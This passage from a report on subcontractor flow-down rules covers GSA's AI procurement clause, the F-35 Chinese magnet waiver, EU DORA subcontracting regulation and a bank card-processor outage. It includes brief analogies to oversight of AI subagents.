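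The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including the contractor's terms of service and click-through agreements. This protects the agency against its contractor but does not automatically change the contractor's agreement with its supplier, to which the government is not a party. Suppose the contractor resells a model from a company whose standard terms let its staff read customers' prompts, and the contractor fails to negotiate an exception. The contractor has then promised the government a protection that it never got from its supplier, and it is responsible for any resulting breach.

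GSA did limit one cost, the expense of decommissioning a system (taking it out of service), which the contractor may owe if the government terminates an order because of the contractor's default. The March draft set no limit on decommissioning costs, and the June draft left the limit to the contracting officer. The final clause caps them at 25% of the affected order, so a contractor that loses a $400,000 order would owe at most $100,000 for decommissioning.

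### Open models

The final clause distinguishes three kinds of openness. In a fully open model, the architecture, parameters, code and datasets are publicly available for inspection. In an open-weight model, the parameters are public but the training code and data are not. An open-LLM component is free, open-source software that is part of a language model system.

The contractor does not have to pass down the requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control for fully open models or open-LLM components. The exception does not cover open-weight models, probably because outsiders can examine what went into a fully open model but can learn little about an open-weight model's training from its published parameters.

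Nvidia therefore got only part of what it wanted. The publisher of an open-weight model will usually fall outside the clause because it handles no government data. But a firm that downloads the model and runs it for an agency still faces the foreign-control requirements, and may find it easier to use a different model. The exception for fully open models removes only those requirements, so the rules on handling data still apply.

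### Which comments changed the text

GSA told contractors not to expect a line-by-line account of its changes, so linking a comment to a change usually requires inference. The move from roles to data matches Nvidia's proposal, and the definition of usage context resembles Tillipman's. The exceptions for open components match a request from BSA, among others. GSA also replaced most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" with a requirement that contractors use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. This addresses much of the complaint that nobody in the middle of a chain can guarantee neutrality. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from Tillipman's reaction.

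GSA rejected other objections. It kept the rule despite Palantir's request to withdraw it, and it kept the prime contractor responsible for other firms' models. It also widened its power to suspend a model. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks several parts of the rule could keep technology companies out of government work.

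### One purchase under the three versions

Suppose an agency orders a chat assistant from a reseller. A model developer trained the main model, built the assistant around it and operates the service on a cloud host's machines. The assistant sorts incoming documents with a second, open-weight model, which the developer downloaded from another company's website. That company, the publisher, has no contract with anyone in the chain beyond a standard public licence and never sees the agency's documents.

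| Firm | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller (prime contractor) | Bound, and answers for every firm below | Bound, and must match each supplier to a role | Bound, and must vet its suppliers and pass the clause down |
| Model developer | A service provider, for which the reseller answers | Bound as developer and integrator | Bound, because it runs the assistant on government data |
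| Cloud host | Probably a service provider, for which the reseller answers | Bound as system operator | Bound if it runs or monitors the models, but probably not if it only rents out servers |
| Publisher of the open-weight model | Probably a service provider, because it licenses the model | Bound as developer, if it would sign | Not bound |

In the March and June columns, the reseller must ensure the compliance of a publisher that is unaware of the reseller. The final clause removes that problem but makes the cloud host's position less certain. A host that only rents out servers may hold every prompt the agency has written without doing any of the listed AI tasks. The clause allows hosting firms access to government data only as far as the contract requires, and the reseller must ensure that the host observes this limit even if the flow-down does not reach it.

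Whether it is best to bind firms by position, role or data depends on the danger. Binding by position covers every supplier without the contractor having to sort them, but it makes the contractor liable for firms it doesn't know. Binding by data works well against leaks, because a firm that never receives the data cannot leak it. It works less well if the fault lies in the model. Under the final clause, a publisher could train an open-weight model to favour certain answers and owe the government nothing, whereas the June draft was meant to bind that publisher. GSA asked in June whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign-controlled changes to a model that could covertly affect its outputs. Against this danger, the final clause relies on the foreign-control requirements, the government's own tests, and a duty to report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a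 model's safeguards or truthfulness.

### An agent that calls another firm's agent

The clause names agentic systems, so it applies when an agency buys an AI agent. If that agent calls a second company's agent while working, whether the clause also covers the second agent depends on what passes between them.

Suppose an official asks the agency's assistant, an AI agent, to arrange a conference, and it sends the attendees' names to a travel company's agent. The travel company now processes government data and operates an AI system to supply a service to the developer in connection with the contract. On a plain reading, it is a subcontractor, and the clause should have passed down to it. If the assistant had asked only for the price of a room in Denver, the travel company would probably have received no government data, though a long series of such questions could reveal the agency's plans.

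The clause binds the travel company, not its agent, because only a supplier, distributor, vendor or firm can be a subcontractor. It is also written for cases where someone has already agreed terms with that company. An agent that finds the travel company mid-task may have only the terms on the company's website. Those terms conflict with the clause. The clause is supposed to prevail, but the travel company never accepted it, so that rule gives the government no contract claim against the company. The developer has failed to pass the clause down, and the reseller has to answer to the agency.

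Such a call would have been hard to reconcile with either draft, because both required 30 days' notice before the contractor added a service provider. Both also required a summary of the steps an agentic system took between question and answer, which would have let the agency find out about the call afterwards. A developer that wants to comply with the final clause can restrict its agent to companies that have already accepted the terms, but the agent could then no longer choose freely among companies.

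## The Chinese magnet in the F-35

GSA's clause took effect only in October 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works. The US ban on foreign metals in weapons is much older. In 2022 the Pentagon learned that every F-35 fighter Lockheed Martin had delivered contained a magnet made with a Chinese alloy, a breach of the ban that had lasted 19 years.

### The ban and the clause

Specialty metals are alloys for demanding uses, including titanium alloys, certain steels and some cobalt alloys. The U.S. Code's *Requirement to buy strategic materials critical to national security from American sources* forbids the Department of Defense to acquire an aircraft or aircraft component containing specialty metal "not melted or produced in the United States", with listed exceptions. In 2018 Congress also banned certain magnets from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, including samarium-cobalt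 magnets, the type in this case. The magnet ban applies to subcontracts at any tier, according to *Executive order tightens covered materials waivers*, a note by the law firm Steptoe.

The department puts the specialty-metals ban into contracts, including those for the F-35, through DFARS clause 252.225-7009, *Restriction on Acquisition of Certain Articles Containing Specialty Metals* (2023). Like the cybersecurity clause, it has a paragraph on subcontracts, which the Defense Acquisition Regulations System revised in 2014.

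### Who supplied what

Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, builds the F-35 from about 300,000 parts, which come from more than 1,700 suppliers. Honeywell supplies the turbomachine, which provides power to start the engine and helps cool the aircraft's systems. Honeywell bought the turbomachine's lubrication pumps from another company. One of that company's suppliers made the magnets in the pumps from a Chinese alloy of cobalt and samarium. The alloy was magnetised in the United States.

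Lockheed did not name the firms below Honeywell, but its spokesperson placed the pump company at the third tier and the alloy's provider at the fifth, according to The War Zone's *F-35 Deliveries Halted After Chinese Alloy Discovered In Key Component (Updated)*. Honeywell sold directly to Lockheed as a first-tier subcontractor, so the pump company would be at the second tier if it supplied Honeywell directly. Either another firm stood between them or Lockheed counted itself as the first tier.

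### Thirty-eight days without deliveries

The pump company told Honeywell about the alloy, though it is unclear what prompted it to do so. Contractors volunteered the information to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors for the department, and the agency told the F-35 programme office on 19 August 2022. According to Lockheed, Honeywell notified it in late August.

*F-35s all contain banned China-made alloy, Pentagon says* (Capaccio, 2022) reported that the magnet had been part of the aircraft since 2003 and was in all of the more than 825 jets delivered. Aviation Week's *Revelation of Chinese Magnet Supplier Triggers F-35 Delivery Crisis* put the number at 850.

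On 31 August the programme office stopped accepting new F-35s. It said the magnet worked properly, could not transmit information and posed no security risk, but the law bars the department from acquiring an aircraft that contains banned metal, regardless of how the metal performs. Lockheed went on building and testing aircraft but had to keep the finished ones. Defense Daily reported that 18 were held back.

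The law allows the Secretary of Defense to accept such aircraft under a national security waiver. The Department of Defense expects a waiver request to estimate the cost and time of replacing the parts and to set out a plan for complying in future. The request must also state whether the contractor passed the clause to its subcontractors and used the exact wording. Officials also want information to help them judge whether the breach was "knowing and willful".

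Breaking Defense (2022) reported that William LaPlante, then the under secretary for acquisition, signed the waiver on 8 October, 38 days after deliveries stopped, and that a copy went to Congress. It covered 126 aircraft awaiting delivery or still due under the same production contract, which the department expected to run until the end of October 2023. Honeywell stopped buying from the alloy's supplier and found an American source. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, compliant parts could go into new aircraft as early as November. Aircraft already in service kept their magnets because replacing them in more than 500 American jets could have been slow and expensive.

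### Why the clause did not stop it

Nobody at the top of the chain seems to have known where the alloy came from. In a February 2022 report quoted by Defense Daily, the department admitted that for decades it had left private companies to keep track of its supply chains. It added that prime contractors had lost some visibility into their suppliers, especially below the third tier. LaPlante told reporters about a chief executive who thought he had 300 suppliers but, after counting, found he probably had 3,000.

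The firm that bought the alloy, at the bottom of the supply chain, presumably knew it was Chinese. It may not have known that the magnets would go into a US fighter, or that a ban applied. It would have learned this from the clause only if every firm above it had passed the clause down, and the companies' public statements don't make clear whether they did.

But some of the ignorance was avoidable. Capaccio reported that about ten years earlier, the Pentagon had given Honeywell a waiver to use Chinese magnets in other F-35 components. That was a good reason to trace every magnet in the parts Honeywell supplied, yet this one stayed in production for another decade. Honeywell could probably have found out by asking its pump supplier, which did eventually tell it.

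The checks that did take place did not cover where the alloy came from. Lockheed said that all supplier parts were inspected at every stage of production, but an inspection for faults will not find a foreign alloy that works. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined five weapon programmes and found that the department relied on its prime contractors to ensure compliance with the specialty-metals rules. The department mainly monitored the supply of the metals and periodically reviewed the prime contractors' quality assurance processes. A prime contractor can pass such a review without any record of where a fifth-tier supplier bought its alloy.

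Officials would have struggled to trace the alloy even if they had tried. They could not have learned the magnet's origin by inspecting the pump that contained it. The department had no contract with the pump company or the firms below it, and it had not required prime contractors to report where their suppliers' materials came from. The law firm Hogan Lovells recounts that Congress changed the rules in 2007 to let subcontractors request waivers, but the department refused to accept their requests because it had no direct contract with them. A small supplier that found banned metal in its own products had to rely on a firm above it to request a waiver.

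A user faces a similar difficulty when a limit concerns how an AI subagent works rather than what it delivers. A subagent that uses a data source the user has forbidden may return the same answer it would have given otherwise. The user then can't detect the breach by inspecting the answer, and needs a record, made while the subagent was working, of which sources it opened.

### What the department knows about its lower tiers

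The department has since tried to learn more about its suppliers, with limited success. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) found that the department depends on more than 200,000 suppliers and has little information about the vast majority of them.

The main federal procurement database is of almost no help in tracing parts like the magnet. It records one country of origin for each product, the one that supplied most of its content, and leaves out subcontracts. It therefore lists the United States as the country of origin for 114 of the 115 F-35 contracts active between fiscal years 2020 and 2024.

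In 2020 the department began building a tool called the Supply Chain Risk Evaluation Environment (SCREEn), starting with the F-35. By April 2025 it held the country of origin for the first- and second-tier suppliers of 30,000 of the aircraft's roughly 40,000 parts. Further down, officials estimated that they had this information for less than 10% of all the suppliers that provide components and raw materials for those parts. The Chinese alloy entered the supply chain well below the first two tiers.

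A second project, started in 2023, gathered data on the prime contractors and first two tiers of suppliers for many weapon systems. It now covers 732 systems and programmes, though the department had paused it by March 2025. Its data on the MQ-9 Reaper drone showed suppliers mostly in the United States, with some in Europe. A separate, deeper study of the same drone found Chinese involvement further down the supply chain. The project's data were accurate for the tiers they covered, but an official who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that the drone had no Chinese involvement.

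The department also learned of later problems with the F-35 without these tools. Lockheed disclosed prohibited magnets a second time, and the department issued another waiver in 2024. GAO concluded that without Lockheed's disclosures the department might not have known that the magnets were Chinese. SCREEn helped only afterwards, when officials used it to check alternative suppliers.

GAO dates the first waiver to 2023, probably because the US government's fiscal year 2023 began on 1 October 2022. It also quotes an official who described six-month production stoppages in 2023 and 2024. That doesn't match press reports of the first case, which described a delivery halt of just over five weeks and no break in production.

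Officials did find one problem themselves when they visited Lockheed's assembly line and noticed robotic arms from a German manufacturer that a Chinese company now owned. The department concluded that the aircraft's safety and quality were unaffected, and Lockheed disconnected the robots from the internet. But these robots were in the prime contractor's own plant, where officials could see them directly.

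Parts are also hard to track after they are made. *Pentagon can’t track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds* (Peck, 2026) reported in November that the GAO had also found that the department "struggles to account" for the aircraft's parts.

### Asking suppliers to say more

A buyer can ask its suppliers for information, but many may not answer. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, used an outside company to survey 63 suppliers of aviation parts, clothing and other goods. According to GAO, 37 agreed to take part, 22 refused or did not reply, and four were undecided. Only five had given complete answers. Those that refused cited the extra work, their trade secrets and the lack of any contract requiring them to answer. Agency officials concluded that they would need contract clauses to get more answers.

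Department officials disagreed about what such clauses would cost. Some thought suppliers already had the information in the software they use to track stock and reorder parts. Others, along with industry representatives, expected large price increases, especially if the department added the clauses to existing contracts. In January 2025 the Defense Business Board, which advises the department, recommended a compromise in which data-sharing clauses would be mandatory, starting with new contracts and high-risk items. Buying the information elsewhere is a poor substitute, since the Air Force found three commercial supply-chain tools were only 60% to 70% accurate.

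Even with a clause, suppliers might not report problems candidly. A firm that reports a Chinese part risks stopping production, and the official who described the F-35 stoppages said the department also stopped paying the contractor. Officials told GAO that the department would probably have to consider protecting suppliers from liability or penalties when they report such problems. One suggested letting suppliers report directly to the department, which would keep trade secrets from the prime contractor. The cybersecurity clause already provides for direct reports, and its rules give some protection to firms that make them.

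GAO recommended that the department set resources, priorities and deadlines for sharing supply-chain data, and make one organisation responsible for adopting the best commercial practices. It also recommended working out the benefits and difficulties of getting country-of-origin information from contractors, for instance by testing a contractual requirement. The department agreed to all three recommendations. In January 2026 it replied that a new supply-chain risk group would do the work and expected to finish by June. GAO recorded these replies but still listed the recommendations as open.

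In July 2026 President Trump signed an order that goes further than GAO had asked. Renshaw (2026) reported in *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules* that the Pentagon must write rules requiring contractors to map the supply chains of designated weapons from raw materials to the finished product. A contractor that wants a waiver will have to show that it searched for alternatives, explain where its materials come from and present a plan to stop using the banned supplier. Contractors that do too little could lose contracts.

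According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the magnet law will widen on 1 January 2027 to cover material mined, refined or separated in any of the four countries, as well as material melted or produced there. Contractors will have to trace metals back to the mine, which is further than the firms in the F-35 chain managed to trace a finished alloy. The department has little power to make suppliers help, because its purchases are less than 0.1% of world demand for rare earths and other critical materials, according to GAO's *Critical Materials* (2024).

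In early December 2026 the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Pentagon officials had told large contractors to expect waivers for urgent cases after the deadline. Suppliers had warned that they could not deliver missiles, munitions and engines using only American and allied materials. In 2022 the department had likewise put getting the aircraft ahead of enforcing the rule. A contractor that expects a waiver has less reason to spend money on tracing its metals.

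## The European Union's rule on banks' subcontractors

European Union law requires a bank's computing supplier to tell the bank before it changes the subcontractors behind an important service, and to give the bank time to object. The Pentagon, by contrast, learned the source of the F-35's magnet alloy 19 years after the part entered production.

The main law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). It has applied since January 2025 to about twenty kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers and payment companies. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, such as cloud hosting, software and data feeds. British banks have separate rules.

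### The bank stays responsible

A bank that buys computing services remains fully responsible for its legal duties. If its supplier's subcontractor loses customers' records, the bank's supervisor holds the bank to account, and the bank cannot blame the supplier in its defence. In the F-35 case, the principal was a government department that could waive the ban for itself. A bank cannot waive DORA and can face penalties, so it has a stronger reason than the department did to find out who is doing the work.

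DORA's strictest contract rules apply to services that support a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption would materially impair the bank's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if failed or defective performance would materially impair the bank's compliance with its licence conditions or its other duties under financial law (Springlex, 2025).

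Card payments meet the first test, and software for booking meeting rooms almost certainly meets neither. A system that flags suspicious transfers would probably meet the second test because the bank would be breaking the law without it, even though the system earns the bank nothing and customers might not notice if it stopped for a week. The bank makes this classification itself. If it wrongly decides that a function is unimportant, the contract will leave out most of the protections described below, much as a defence contractor's mistake about a drawing can leave the cybersecurity clause out of its subcontracts.

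For a critical or important function, the contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract the service, or a material part of it, and on what conditions. It must also give the bank, anyone the bank appoints and the bank's supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

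### Regulation 2025/532, article by article

DORA left the detailed conditions for subcontracting to a second, shorter law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025). It came into force on 22 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ* (2025). It has seven articles, the last of which only sets the starting date.

**Article 1** requires a bank to consider its size and risk when applying the rest of the rule. It lists factors that can make a subcontracting chain riskier, including its length, the countries where subcontractors work and store data, the kind of data they receive, and heavy dependence on one subcontractor. The bank should also consider whether any authority already supervises the subcontractor, and whether subcontracting would make it harder to move the service to another supplier. **Article 2** makes the parent company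 of a banking group responsible for applying the rules consistently across the group. Subcontractors in the bank's own group are not exempt.

**Article 3** requires the bank to decide, before it signs, whether to allow subcontracting at all. It may sign only if it has assessed that ten conditions hold. Several concern the supplier, which must be able to judge a potential subcontractor's operational and financial abilities, identify all the subcontractors behind the critical service and tell the bank about them. The supplier must also have enough staff, money and expertise to monitor the risks from subcontractors. Its subcontracts must let the bank meet its legal duties, and each subcontractor must give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access and inspection as the supplier does.

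The remaining conditions require the bank to have enough expertise of its own to monitor the subcontracted service, and to have assessed what would happen if a subcontractor failed, the risks of the subcontractors' locations, the bank's dependence on particular suppliers, and any obstacles to an audit. The bank must reassess these conditions periodically. It may use the supplier's risk assessments, but this does not reduce its responsibility.

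At this stage the supplier may not have chosen all its subcontractors, and it will probably replace some during the contract, so the bank is largely approving how the supplier chooses them. The US government's approval of a contractor's purchasing system works similarly.

**Article 4** sets out what the contract between the bank and the supplier must contain. It must identify which services the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions. The supplier must take responsibility for its subcontractors' work, monitor it continuously and report on it to the bank. It must assess the risks of each subcontractor's location, and keep the service running if a subcontractor fails. The contract must also require the supplier to put certain terms into its subcontracts:

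- the subcontractor's duties to monitor its own service and report to the supplier, and to the bank if the parties agree;
- contingency plans, with the level of service the subcontractor must maintain under them;
- security standards;
- rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisors.

This is a specific flow-down clause, but unlike the defence cybersecurity clause, it passes down the subjects a contract must cover instead of fixed wording. A bank's supplier can therefore draft security terms to suit a data centre or a software tester. But the terms can weaken as each firm rewrites them.

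Article 4 also lacks a paragraph like the one that extends the defence clause to every tier. It requires continuity "throughout the chain of subcontractors", but its provisions on what subcontracts must contain refer to the supplier's contracts with "its subcontractors". They do not expressly require a subcontractor to repeat the terms in its contracts with the next tier. A careful bank will therefore ask for that duty in its own contract.

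Privity is also an obstacle to the audit right. The regulation requires the subcontractor to grant the right, but national law determines whether the bank can enforce it in court. French and German law both let a contract give a third party an enforceable right, provided the contract makes that intention clear. If the subcontract refers only vaguely to "applicable regulatory requirements", the bank may be unable to enforce the right, like the New York restaurant owner whose indemnity did not let it sue.

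Under Article 5, the contract must require the supplier to tell the bank of any intended material change to its subcontracting early enough for the bank to assess the effect on its own risks and on the supplier's ability to perform. The contract must set a "reasonable notice period", and the supplier may go ahead only once the bank has approved the change or the period has ended without an objection. If the bank thinks the change exceeds its risk tolerance, it must tell the supplier before the period ends, object, and request modifications.

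A bank that does not reply has therefore accepted the change. This stops a slow bank from holding up its supplier indefinitely, but it also means a bank can accept a change without anyone there reading the notice. The regulation also leaves the parties to define a "material" change and to choose the number of days. A supplier with hundreds of bank customers will want one short period for all of them.

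Under Article 6, the contract may let the bank terminate in three situations: when the supplier makes a change despite the bank's objection, when it makes a change before the notice period ends without the bank's approval, and when it subcontracts a critical service without explicit permission in the contract. A supplier therefore may not subcontract a critical service if the contract does not mention subcontracting it, but may go ahead with a change if the bank does not respond before the notice period ends.

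An introductory paragraph of the regulation describes a wider right to leave, whenever a bank's assessment shows that a change carries too much risk. Under Article 6, the bank can leave only if the supplier has gone ahead with a change improperly. In either form, the threat to leave may be weak in practice, because replacing the software that runs a bank's payments can take many months, and the supplier knows this. DORA requires banks to keep exit plans for critical services, partly to make the threat believable.

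An AI orchestrator may choose its subagents seconds before it uses them, which leaves a user no useful notice period. Article 4 of the regulation adapts more easily to AI agents, because it has the bank specify in advance which services the supplier may subcontract and on what conditions.

### The article the Commission deleted

DORA told the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, to draft the standard. They sent their draft to the European Commission on 17 July 2024. The adopted regulation is shorter than that draft. Article 5 of the draft would have required banks to monitor the chain of subcontractors behind a critical service. Article 5 of the adopted text covers a different subject.

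The introductory paragraphs of the adopted regulation keep most of the authorities' reasons. A bank often depends on firms it has no contract with, its supplier may pass on incomplete information, and the bank has little power to get that information directly from the subcontractors. The paragraphs therefore call it "essential" for banks to identify the overall chain of subcontractors when it may be long or complex.

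The draft demanded less than "the whole chain" suggests. According to the European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the draft was meant to make banks monitor the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service. *The European Commission rejects the RTS on subcontracting under DORA*, a note by the Irish law firm Dillon Eustace, adds that a bank could rely on its supplier's information "where appropriate". Much of the monitoring might therefore have consisted of reading the supplier's reports, which had caused the concern.

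The Commission rejected the draft on 21 January 2025, four days after DORA began to apply. Article 30(5) of DORA let the authorities specify the elements a bank must "determine and assess" when its supplier subcontracts critical services. The Commission concluded that the draft's rules on monitoring the chain of subcontractors went beyond that mandate because they were not specifically linked to the conditions for subcontracting. It wanted the article containing those rules removed, along with the paragraph explaining it.

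The decision concerned legal powers and did not settle whether banks ought to monitor the chain. There are reasonable practical arguments on both sides. The supplier that hires a subcontractor has the contract and the technical knowledge, and it would be wasteful for hundreds of banks to each monitor the same cloud company's maintenance staff. But a supplier has little reason to report its own poor choices, and the bank is legally responsible for them.

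In their opinion of 7 March 2025 the authorities accepted the deletion and proposed no changes. They reminded banks that two duties remained, one in DORA's Article 29 and the other in the rules on registers. The Commission adopted the regulation on 24 March and published it on 2 July. By then DORA had applied to banks for more than five months without the final conditions for subcontracting. Banks with older contracts must amend them as soon as possible and document a timetable, but the regulation sets no deadline.

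### The duty that survives below the first subcontractor

Article 29 of DORA, which Springlex's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022) reproduces, covers the risks a bank must weigh before it signs a contract, such as whether it could easily replace the supplier. Where the contract allows subcontracting of a critical service, Article 29(2) also requires the bank to assess whether, and how, a long or complex chain of subcontractors could reduce its ability to monitor the work fully or its supervisor's ability to supervise the bank.

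The other surviving duty is to keep a register of ICT contracts. For critical services, the bank must list the subcontractors, at any tier, that effectively underpin the service, including any whose disruption would impair the service's security or continuity. The register ranks the direct supplier 1, its subcontractor 2, and so on.

So a bank must assess the chain and be able to name the important firms in it, however far down they are. It must also repeat the risk assessment in Article 3 as circumstances change. The deletion removed the separate duty to keep monitoring the chain. A bank could comply by getting an accurate list from its supplier every year and never contacting anyone on it, although its supervisor might ask how it had concluded that it could monitor the work.

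Even so, with the register, EU supervisors can see more of the subcontracting chain than the Pentagon can. But the bank compiles much of the register from what the supplier tells it, and a supplier that doesn't know its subcontractors' suppliers can't fill in the lower ranks.

### The guidelines for other outsourced work

Banks also outsource work that is not primarily computing, such as handling cash or processing paper forms. The European Banking Authority (EBA), one of the three supervisory authorities, issued outsourcing guidelines in 2019 that covered both kinds of work. Mondaq's *Third party risk management* describes outsourcing as having another party perform a function that the firm would otherwise perform itself.

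Much of the regulation on sub-outsourcing was already in the 2019 guidelines. A contract for a critical or important function should state whether the supplier may sub-outsource it. If it may, the supplier should notify the bank of planned changes, and the bank should either be able to object or have to approve them explicitly. The bank should agree to sub-outsourcing only if the subcontractor undertakes to comply with the law and the contract, and grants the bank and its supervisors the same access and audit rights as the supplier did. To save effort, banks may share an audit with the supplier's other customers or use certificates from outside assessors, though for critical work they should not rely on certificates alone indefinitely.

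The guidelines have less legal force than the regulation, which applies directly in every member state. National supervisors and banks must make every effort to follow the guidelines, and a supervisor that does not intend to comply must explain why.

On 8 July 2025 the EBA opened a consultation on replacing the guidelines to fit with DORA (EBA, 2025). It published the final text, EBA/GL/2026/09, on 18 September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), the new guidelines leave ICT services to DORA but cover all other third-party services, whether or not they count as outsourcing, with exceptions such as statutory audits and immaterial services. They keep rules on subcontracting and audit rights, and focus on critical or important functions.

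They also extend the register, so that if a non-ICT supplier depends on an ICT subcontractor that effectively underpins a critical service, the bank should record that subcontractor. Suppose a company processes a bank's paper mortgage files and stores the scans with a cloud host. The host belongs in the register even though the processing company's service may fall under the guidelines.

The guidelines have no application date yet. Once they apply, the 2019 text will lapse, and banks will have two years to update existing contracts that support critical functions. Morrison Foerster expects difficulty with services that combine ICT with other work, because the bank must decide whether the ICT part is large enough to bring the service under DORA. A call centre that answers most customers with software is a likely example.

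### Supervising the largest suppliers directly

Contracts alone give a small bank little influence over a company such as Microsoft, so DORA also has EU authorities supervise the most important ICT suppliers directly. The authorities choose these "critical" providers by considering how much damage a failure would do across the financial system, how important the dependent banks are, and how hard the provider would be to replace. They also count indirect reliance, so a cloud host with few bank customers could still qualify if many banks' software suppliers run their systems on it.

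The registers provide much of the information for this. A single bank sees only its own chains, but the authorities can combine thousands of registers and find companies that appear at the second or third rank in many of them. A provider can also apply for designation, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/295* (2025) specifies the information it must supply.

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025, with 19 companies:

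| Main business | Designated providers |
|---|---|
| Cloud platforms | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft |
| Business software and systems | IBM, Oracle, SAP, FIS |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data | Bloomberg, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

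One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each provider. It can inspect the provider's premises and demand documents, including information about firms to which the provider has outsourced operations. If the provider does not cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €1 million a day.

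The Lead Overseer can also recommend that a provider not enter into a further subcontract, only if the subcontractor is outside the EU, the work concerns banks' critical or important functions, and the overseer sees a clear and serious risk to financial stability or to the banks.

A provider can decline to follow a recommendation without incurring the daily penalty. It has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. If its explanation is inadequate, the overseer makes that public. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. The authorities can get information directly from the provider, but if it refuses to change its behaviour, they have to act through its customers. Most suppliers and subcontractors are too small to be designated, so the contract remains the only way to reach them.

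### When the last firm in the chain changes

Suppose a bank uses a software firm to run its card payments. The firm runs the system on a cloud host's machines, and the host pays a support contractor to maintain the servers at night. The software firm is the bank's direct supplier, the cloud host is a first-tier subcontractor, and the support contractor is a second-tier one. The host now wants to replace the support contractor with a cheaper one outside the EU.

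The bank first has to work out whether this change matters under the rules. It does here, because the contractor's engineers can log in to the servers and restart them, so a mistake could stop the payments. The contractor therefore effectively underpins a critical service and belongs in the bank's register at rank 3. The change wouldn't matter if the contractor only handled the host's invoices.

| Step | Who tells whom | What requires it |
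|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cloud host tells the software firm about the planned replacement | Only the contract between them |
| 2 | The software firm tells the bank | The notice term that Article 5 requires in the bank's contract |
| 3 | The bank approves, objects or stays silent | The same contract, within its notice period |
| 4 | The software firm passes any objection to the host | Only the contract between the software firm and the host |
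| 5 | The bank updates its register, which its supervisor can inspect | DORA |

The support contractors do not have to tell the bank anything unless their contracts require it. The bank's supervisor does not receive a separate notice each time a subcontractor changes.

Step 1 is the weakest. The regulation requires notice of material changes to the software firm's subcontracting arrangements, but it is debatable whether these include changes the host makes to its own arrangements. An introductory paragraph refers to relevant changes "within their ICT subcontracting chain", which supports including them. The bank can settle the question by requiring notice of changes at any tier, but the software firm can only keep that promise if the host has promised to notify it.

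The periods also have to fit together. If the software firm takes 10 days to assess a new contractor and the bank then has 30 days to respond, 60 days' notice from the host leaves 20 days to deal with an objection. If the host's standard terms give only 30 days' notice, the new contractor starts work 10 days before the bank's time runs out. The American builders whose subcontractors had the same 21 days as they did faced this problem too.

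If the bank objects in time, the software firm can ask the host to keep the old contractor, but the host may refuse because it serves thousands of customers. Article 5 forbids the software firm to implement a change over the bank's objection, but here the host makes the change. The software firm can then argue that it implemented nothing, and that the bank has no right to end the contract under Article 6. A bank that wants a clear right to leave should write the contract so that a change by any subcontractor counts as a change by the software firm.

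If the host is one of the 19 designated providers, its Lead Overseer can ask about the new contractor and, if the risk is serious enough, recommend against hiring it. Otherwise, the bank can only accept the new contractor, negotiate safeguards such as supervised logins, or start moving its card payments to another supplier.

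## Raphaels and TSB: failures at banks' indirect suppliers

British regulators have fined two banks over computer failures at companies that the banks depended on but did not properly oversee. They fined R. Raphael & Sons (Raphaels) in 2019 over a breakdown at a subcontractor on Christmas Eve 2015, and TSB in 2022 over a badly managed move to a computer system that a sister company had built with 85 subcontractors. Two regulators investigated each case. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how banks treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises their financial safety.

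### From the bank to the card processor

Raphaels was a small bank that had about 5.3 million prepaid cards in issue in 2016 and left most of the work of running them to other companies. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2019) describes how the bank contracted with a card programme manager, which marketed the cards, dealt with cardholders and hired a card processor to approve or decline each payment. The processor was therefore a first-tier subcontractor, and the bank could not issue a working card without it.

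Raphaels had some direct control over the processor. It approved the programme manager's choice of processor in writing and signed a separate "compliance agreement" with each processor. But that agreement was mainly for emergencies in which a programme manager stopped responding. It let the bank order the processor to block particular payments, and did not set out the processor's other duties in full.

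Those duties were in the bank's contract with the programme manager. The manager had to obtain a processing service with "no single point of failure", a backup site that the processor tested every year, and recovery within four hours. The bank could also ask to see the processor's recovery plans. This was a fairly good, specific clause, and anyone could check the four-hour limit. However, the programme manager and the processor agreed their own service levels in a contract that Raphaels had no part in setting, and some of those levels did not match what the bank needed.

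### Christmas Eve 2015

At 4:22 a.m. on 24 December 2015, two of the processor's seven database instances (programs that manage stored data) failed. Those two handled the customer and payment data for Raphaels' cards. The processor had a second data centre for emergencies, but its recovery plan allowed staff to switch to it only if all seven instances failed, so they had to build a standby system by hand, which took more than seven hours.

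The same fault also disabled the processor's automatic system for warning its clients by email or text message. At 7:15 the processor's staff told the programme managers but not the bank. Two of the managers told the bank at 9:00, more than four and a half hours after the breakdown began. Similarly, if an AI subagent reports its errors through the system it is working on, a fault in that system can also block the reports.

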